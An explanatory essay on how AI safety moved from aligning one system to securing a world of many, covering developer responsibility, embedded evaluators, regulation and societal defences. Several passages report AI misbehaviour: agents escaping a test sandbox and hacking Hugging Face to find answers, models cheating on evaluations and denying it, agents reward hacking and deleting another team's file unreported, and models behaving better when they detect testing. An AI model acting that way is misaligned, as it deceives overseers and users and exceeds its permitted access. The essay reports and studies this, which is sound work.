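# From aligning one lab's AI to making a world of many AI systems safe

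## How the question moved from one AI system to many

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. A large part of the field works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. For most of the field's history, researchers treated alignment as a problem about one developer and one very capable system. Many now think that view is too narrow, because many organisations build capable systems, a great many people run them, and the systems increasingly interact. Researchers disagree about who should make such a world safe and who should be held responsible when something goes wrong.

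A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction. It might search the web, edit files and pass part of the job to another agent. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and its developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On those figures, if a frontier developer withholds a dangerous capability, the rest of the world may have a year at most before open-weight models have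 it too.

### Bostrom's single system

The older picture owes a great deal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom thought civilisation was more likely than not to end up with a singleton. For him, its main attraction was that it could end arms races that rival powers cannot end among themselves, but he also warned that "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes bad, other states can overtake it, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton lacks these checks because it has no neighbours. The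 opposite condition is plural AI, a world in which many parties hold AI systems of roughly comparable power.

In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the subject to a wide public, Bostrom compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A machine smarter than us could become a singleton, a machine that decides everything, by gaining what he called a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group. Leading projects in past technology races were typically ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether such a lead is decisive depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

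The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path, the second six months behind the first (the example is not Bostrom's). If capability doubles every two years, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/24), or about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2^6, or 64. The effect is stronger in the accelerating takeoff Bostrom considered, where a second project could begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence. Other factors could widen or narrow the gap. Ideas may leak, governments may regulate or seize the winner's gains, and a project far enough ahead may find it easy to stay there. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to make itself a singleton.

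If all this is right, the goals of the first system to get that far would settle the outcome. Rivals, regulators and armies would have neither the time nor the strength to correct it, so only its developers could act, and they would have to do so beforehand. Aligning that one system would therefore be nearly the whole of AI safety.

People still hold this expectation, though often about a country rather than a project. For example, *The Free World Must Prevail* in Situational Awareness bases its case for American leadership on the claim that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

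It had critics from the beginning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method normally sells or leases it, because the method is worth more at scale, and the group also does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely. He accepted that a fast enough change, particularly one that took the world by surprise, would give somebody a decisive advantage. The two men therefore disagreed more about the speed of change than about the logic. Grace added that, whatever the speed, an AI program could be more capable, summed over all its copies, than the rest of humanity and still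 hold no strategic advantage, because the copies might work for different people.

### Drexler's AI services

Christiano doubted that one project would pull ahead. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, questioned whether whatever pulled ahead would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had modelled advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker who picks actions to achieve goals. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. He argued that people want services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a medical plan.

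Drexler's standard example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of physics, psychology and history, which would make it a better translator without giving it any plan for the world. Drexler held that a very wide range of work is bounded in this way. General capability would then come from a large and growing stock of such services, including the service of developing new ones. He called this comprehensive AI services. In a talk that EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. He avoided the term "AGI" because it makes listeners think of an agent. His account includes agents, but only as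 one kind of product.

Drexler also applied this idea to self-improvement. In the older account, a machine rewrites itself, becomes better at rewriting itself, and escapes its makers' control. Drexler observed that AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, training and testing them, and comparing results. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and progress can become very fast without any one system improving itself. The products stay separate from the process that builds them, so people can test a product before they use it.

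Drexler also argued against the assumption that many very capable systems must in practice behave as one. Rational agents with different aims have no standard way to merge those aims, and they may compete. One system can propose a plan and another can look for faults in it, and a user who distrusts the first can ask its competitor. He thought such independent review would work even among superintelligent systems, provided that they were diverse.

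He attached substantial caveats to the model. He expected perverse interactions among services to be routine. He conceded that services good enough to build anything could also build the dangerous kind of agent, and he thought somebody probably would build one unless others prevented it. He said the model mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but doesn't solve it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response by someone who had discussed the model with him several times, called the ideas important but many of the conclusions doubtful.

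Seven years on, Drexler's forecast looks half right. He judged the practical incentives for building AGI agents to be surprisingly weak, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and that their autonomy also increased. The agents he had in mind, though, were open-ended and modified themselves, while most agents sold today carry out tasks for a customer. Developers have also automated their research piece by piece, much as he described.

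### Critch and Krueger's four cases

Drexler divided AI into many services, but one company could own them all, and he said much less about AI with many owners. A year later, Critch and Krueger (2020) addressed that case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They described the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which someone hands a task to a system, and they sorted cases by the number of people or institutions delegating and the number of AI systems they rely on. In single/single delegation, one person or institution relies on one system, as when a lawyer uses an assistant program. A firm that runs a fleet of warehouse robots is an example of single/multi delegation, several ministries that share one forecasting system are an example of multi/single, and rival banks with rival trading programs are an example of multi/multi.

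The human side of this count is the number of stakeholders, meaning whoever the system is supposed to serve, not the number of developers. An institution counts as one stakeholder only if it is united enough to act like one person. A single frontier developer whose model serves ten thousand competing businesses has therefore already produced a multi/multi world.

Critch and Krueger noted that most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with the single/single case. They found this understandable, because getting a system to do what even one person wants is hard enough. Five years later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) still described most alignment methods as designed for a single powerful system.

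Critch and Krueger objected that the single/single case will not last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and competing groups, having seen what is possible, will reproduce it. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. It conflicts with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, because it implies that one party's success brings in others. However, copying takes time, so a fast enough takeoff would defeat the thesis. The thesis describes incentives and doesn't estimate how long copying would take.

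They cited one hopeful and one worrying precedent for what having many AI systems would mean for safety. The hopeful one was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists found the damage. The worrying one was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted to produce one of the most dramatic episodes in the history of financial markets. They did not claim to know which precedent would prove the better guide, but they recommended working on multi/multi problems before the world needs the answers.

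One of their scenarios has no counterpart in the older picture. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm and uses it to acquire the missing ability, and then no one can stop the system. Neither group built the dangerous system alone, so each could have tested its own work thoroughly and found nothing that would end the world.

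### Three separate claims

The wider view of safety contains at least three claims, though people who favour it tend to present it as one idea. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Safety depends on how systems interact as well as on each model. The flash crash and the tale of the two groups both illustrate this.

The view that much of the response must come from outside the developers has become mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its agenda, beside risk assessment, development and control, citing the growing number of incidents. Societal resilience means society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a dangerous capability is widely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has a section on building resilience.

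(c) The idea that having many AIs is itself a protection is older than Bostrom's book. According to a reader's transcript beneath Grace's summary, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro told a Stanford audience in 2007 that humans would probably be too slow to monitor AIs, "but AIs could monitor AIs", under a kind of constitution that all of them had an interest in upholding.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others, as an imaginary electricity grid shows. Five companies' agents each run a fifth of the grid. An engineer who holds only (a) fears that well-behaved agents will react to one another's moves and cause a blackout. She wants the five developers to test their agents together before release, and she would prefer fewer agents. A security officer who holds only (b) fears one criminal with one open-weight model that is good at finding flaws in software. He would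 fear this even if no other AI existed, and he wants the grid operator to repair its software because the model's developer can no longer withdraw the model. An economist who holds only (c) likes the arrangement because a faulty agent can black out only a fifth of the country. She thinks each developer can test its own agent separately and no one else needs to do anything.

The economist's version of (c) claims only that having many AI systems limits the damage. Omohundro's version, in which AIs police one another, also needs part of (a), because policing is an interaction and can fail like any other. The flash crash supports (a) and, if anything, counts against (c), though people who welcome a world of many AI systems often cite it.

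Five positions have grown out of these claims and out of resistance to them.

- Position one: the developer must secure safety, model by model, because it can shape and test a model before anyone else uses it.
- Position two: society must build defences outside the models, a view towards which OpenAI has moved, to judge by Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, who now calls technical alignment "only one part of the puzzle".
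- Position three: many AIs in many hands will keep one another in check, so that no single system or owner can dominate.
- Position four: interacting AIs need institutions of their own, all the more so if general intelligence first appears, as Tomašev and colleagues think it may, in a network of lesser agents.
- Position five: spreading the task weakens accountability, because each party to a harm can point to the others.

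## Position one: safety must be secured by the developer, model by model

Someone can want developers to remain central to AI safety without sharing Bostrom's expectation that one system will pull far ahead. Even if a hundred companies build capable models and none gains a decisive lead, each model still comes from one company, which decides how to train it, whom to sell it to and whether to release it. The position therefore relies on firm-level safety, meaning the measures a developer applies to its own models: training, testing, limits on access, monitoring and decisions not to release.

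### The case for the developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends, he argues, on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

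Only the developer can do most of these things. A hospital that rents access to a model can write instructions for it, restrict what staff do with it, or cancel the contract. It can't retrain the model, and it usually can't inspect the model's weights. If the hospital cancels, the model stays on sale to everyone else.

The developer is also the first to learn of a danger, because its staff run the model before any customer does and hold the training records, test results and logs. Outsiders see what the company chooses to show them. Anthropic concedes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

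A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models scheme against their overseers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Society will struggle to prepare for a model it has not heard of, and some models may never go on sale. But the July attack hit another company, so it also lends some support to the case for stronger defences outside the developers.

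A developer trains a model once and then runs as many copies as customers will pay for, so any flaw in the weights is in every copy. If the developer still runs the model, a repair can reach every copy too. A repair can't reach every copy of an open-weight model, so any flaw the developer fails to fix before publication may stay unfixed.

The last step in the argument is that some harms would leave no time to fix a failed defence. Many defences improve after something has gone wrong. Banks refund fraud victims and then tighten their checks, and investigators study one air crash to prevent the next. That would be too late for an engineered disease that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. For harms of that kind, a safeguard that stops the model from helping is worth more than a good response afterwards.

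Together these steps make a strong case that nobody can replace the developer's work. They don't show that the work is good enough, and they assume the developer will do it.

### Training, thresholds and tests

Developers begin with alignment training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so training that teaches a model to behave well can also teach it to please the grader. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI found models increasingly favouring the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as this training went on.

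Partly for this reason, developers also write safety frameworks. These are policies in which a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model against that threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model crosses it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, applies such thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

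A threshold replaces the vague question of whether a model is safe with one that a test can answer. But each framework covers only the dangers its writers chose, so two developers can each follow a framework faithfully and still test for different dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on another framework, assesses cyber attack, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its list shares cyber attack and AI research with OpenAI's, but little else.

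Thresholds also depend on models not cheating in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It defines cheating as taking any shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task or breaks its rules. In its cyber tests, which ran each model 475 times, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

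A model that cheats on a capability test can look more able than it is, which might lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need. Leaving out necessary safeguards is more dangerous, and this could happen if a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it will after release. Apollo Research lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the reasons not to rely on a check just before release.

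### Outside assessors in the companies

If the developer knows the most about a model and also judges its safety, an obvious remedy is to give outside evaluators internal access. In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators roughly the access an Anthropic employee has, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Under an arrangement it announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic gave up any veto over them. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic likens the evaluators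 to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike METR, which can only publish, bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change what it does.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, is an early example of how much the right to redact can matter. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what it showed.

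OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits each to an agreed scope and lets the company redact confidential material and ask for publication delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to tell the public what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

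Huo Jingnan's report for NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but he too judged that it had not kept Altman's pledge.

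This is a useful test of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He thinks that one company's good practice can pull others along through the market for staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Anthropic's promise about evaluators quickly led OpenAI to make a matching one, but the programme that followed fell short of Anthropic's terms. The effect therefore seems to be real but partial. Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, because it works best for a company in the lead, but a careful company that takes the lead speeds up the whole field.

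### Other companies' models

One developer's care does not make another developer's models safer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, gives some idea of how much models from different developers differ. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly.

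Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheated if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

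The table gives a selection of the results. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
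| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places in a ranking of AI agents by how often they cheat. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and customers can choose either. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

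Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can learn little from the developer's name. That is a good reason to check safety model by model. The range also suggests that a developer can achieve a low rate, though the test can't show how much of the gap comes from the developer's care. Some of it may come from differences in ability, since an agent that can do the job has less reason to cheat.

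An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. A buyer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating far more often than 4% of the time.

These were ordinary tasks, and deleting a colleague's file is not a catastrophe. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a warning sign for higher-stakes settings. This argument has some experimental support. InternetUA cites a study Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

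### A law for every developer

Defenders of the developer's role mostly accept that goodwill won't close this gap. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now want laboratories to agree on shared limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

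Amodei goes further and asks for legislation. Even if Anthropic and most of its rivals were perfectly safe, he writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his proposals:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
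2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block internal training or use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

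The case for making the developer secure safety also supports the power over internal training and use, because a law covering only releases would miss harm that starts inside the company. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment and has put off training its next model from November until January at the earliest.

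The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, though the waits would delay progress by less than that if other research continued during them.

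Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the suspicion that the companies may want rules that cement their position and block new competitors. A rich company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. Sacks himself holds a version of position one that leaves out the law. In September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that safety was the developers' job and that the fears were turning into a panic.

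Some who share the suspicion want more regulation. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said this. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules, but not ones supplied by Anthropic and OpenAI. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the November plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the plan to hurt the company.

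In Amodei's defence, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A small company would avoid the cost, at least until it became a serious rival. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep the companies from drafting the law, but a weaker reason to have no law, because a company can profit from a rule and still be right that one careless competitor could do great harm.

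The exemption for companies behind the frontier is a bigger problem for the position. How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, and the frontier keeps moving. Open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind, so a model that the law exempts next year could match one that it would cover today, depending on how legislators define "near" the frontier. Against China, Amodei relies on export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection against the theft of model weights. Those measures can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they can't recall weights that somebody has already published.

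## Position two: society must build defences outside the models

A law can make a developer test a model or delay its release, but sooner or later somebody else will build a model that can do the same things. People who hold the second position therefore want society to assume that each dangerous capability will spread, and to prepare for it. Few of them want developers to stop working on alignment, but they think depending on it is a mistake.

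### Why restrictions wear out

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls quickly as chips improve and researchers find more efficient ways to train models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3.

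If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to build today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. One company's price for one model is weak evidence for a steady rate, but other estimates are also in years rather than decades. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, estimates that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, says the gap is often only a couple of years.

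Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a government can keep watching the most advanced models by watching the few companies that can afford to build them. Stopping anyone from getting an AI's help with smallpox is harder, because the government has to control a fixed level of capability that gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

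Safeguards can also fail long before costs fall. Bernardi and colleagues note that some developers release models without safeguards, that small teams can cheaply remove them from open-weight models, and that models leak. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a separate argument that would hold even if models never spread. They point out that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal planning a fraud might ask one model to summarise an employee's social media posts and then ask for a persuasive email to that employee. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Only the criminal's own software shows how the requests fit together, and the model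 has no access to it. The argument is convincing for tasks with everyday uses, but less so for a request to make a virus spread more easily, since very few people have an innocent reason to ask.

### Acting after a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new AI system to serious damage into five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Developers and regulators can intervene at the first two steps by not building the capability or by limiting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues call intervention at the last three steps adaptation. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Adaptation consists of avoidance, which makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive; defence, which makes it less likely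 to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage if it does succeed.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient. Suppose a criminal uses AI to send such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. As avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter some criminals. Some messages will still arrive, so as defence the company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious email, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

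Now suppose the criminal gets in, copies a weapon design and sells it to a foreign state. The company can still limit the damage if it has planted false documents among the real ones. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, because a design is often of little use without people who know how to build from it. These measures don't require changing the AI model, and they would also work against a criminal who wrote the messages by hand.

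With several layers, no single one has to be very good. With invented numbers, if avoidance prevents half the attempts, defence stops nine in ten of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the original damage remains. But the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. For example, an AI system that can both find unlisted staff and fool trained readers weakens two layers at once.

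Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims for the particular measures. Their evidence that adaptation works comes from older technologies. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to *Societal Adaptation*, Bernardi observes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags helped too, but manufacturers build these into the car before selling it, so the example supports position one about as well as position two.

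Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring the result. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle. Adaptation can be slow. For example, society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

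### Using the delay

Toner treats the delay before a capability spreads as time to prepare. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts most of their premises, including that society is not ready and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the goal of holding the capability back indefinitely.

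Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They need to finish preparing before it ends, and Toner sees two ways to give them more time. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, and forecasters can predict a capability before any model has it. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier and forecasters give a year's warning, defenders have 15 to 24 months.

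She thinks one such buffer had already begun by 2025, for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to providing such help. She stresses that she is no expert in biosecurity, but suggests that governments screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand the monitoring of outbreaks and invest in treatments that work against many pathogens. To defend against cyberattacks, she would teach the operators of power grids and similar systems what to expect, and build the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything as good.

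Some of the defences on Toner's list could be ready within 15 months. A government can buy masks in that time, but researchers have been looking for a universal flu vaccine for decades. A buffer can also disappear suddenly if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner recognises this, and says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

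Her strategy also needs developers to cooperate. A company that published a frontier model's weights on the day it finished training would cut the buffer to whatever warning the forecasters had given. Bernardi and colleagues likewise recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model so that everyone else has time to adapt.

### Technology that favours the defender

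Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change which technologies people build in the first place. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He thinks it is a mistake to speed up all technology or to slow it all down, and would speed up the kinds that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack. He has four fields in mind:

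- biological defence, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines;
- physical defence, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break;
- cyber defence, where people can easily agree who the attacker is;
- information defence, such as tools for judging disputed claims, where they can't.

His reasons are partly political. He argues that Switzerland could hand so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people look for a protector, and the protector may stay in charge permanently. He therefore wants defences that work without requiring trust in a central authority.

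According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies that build defensive technology. But Buterin admits that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. AI that finds flaws in software is an obvious example. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites researchers to test whether training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, while barely improving its skill at attack. The company, which publishes open-weight models, presents this as a hypothesis.

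The objection Buterin found most compelling was that nobody will finish the defences in time if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He responded with two ways to slow AI development. The milder one is legal liability, which he would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing catastrophic harm, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would make industrial AI chips stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. In an emergency, the world could then cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

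The chip scheme is a surprising proposal from an advocate of decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's large-scale AI by withholding its signature. Buterin considers both measures stopgaps, because computing power keeps getting cheaper, but he evidently doubts that defence alone would be ready in time.

### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about time, because they expect AI to change society at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They would place the main defences against misuse "downstream" of the model, where an attacker has to act on the world. The defences against fraudulent email are spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and secure operating systems, which engineers have been improving for decades. The defences against biological weapons are checks on people who order the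 materials.

They also think that restricting access to capable models is a brittle defence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and even that has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no equivalent material. Restriction depends entirely on controlling access to models, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could end that control. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime.

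Thompson argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these three features it has: restricting people because of harms that haven't yet happened, burdening people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking.

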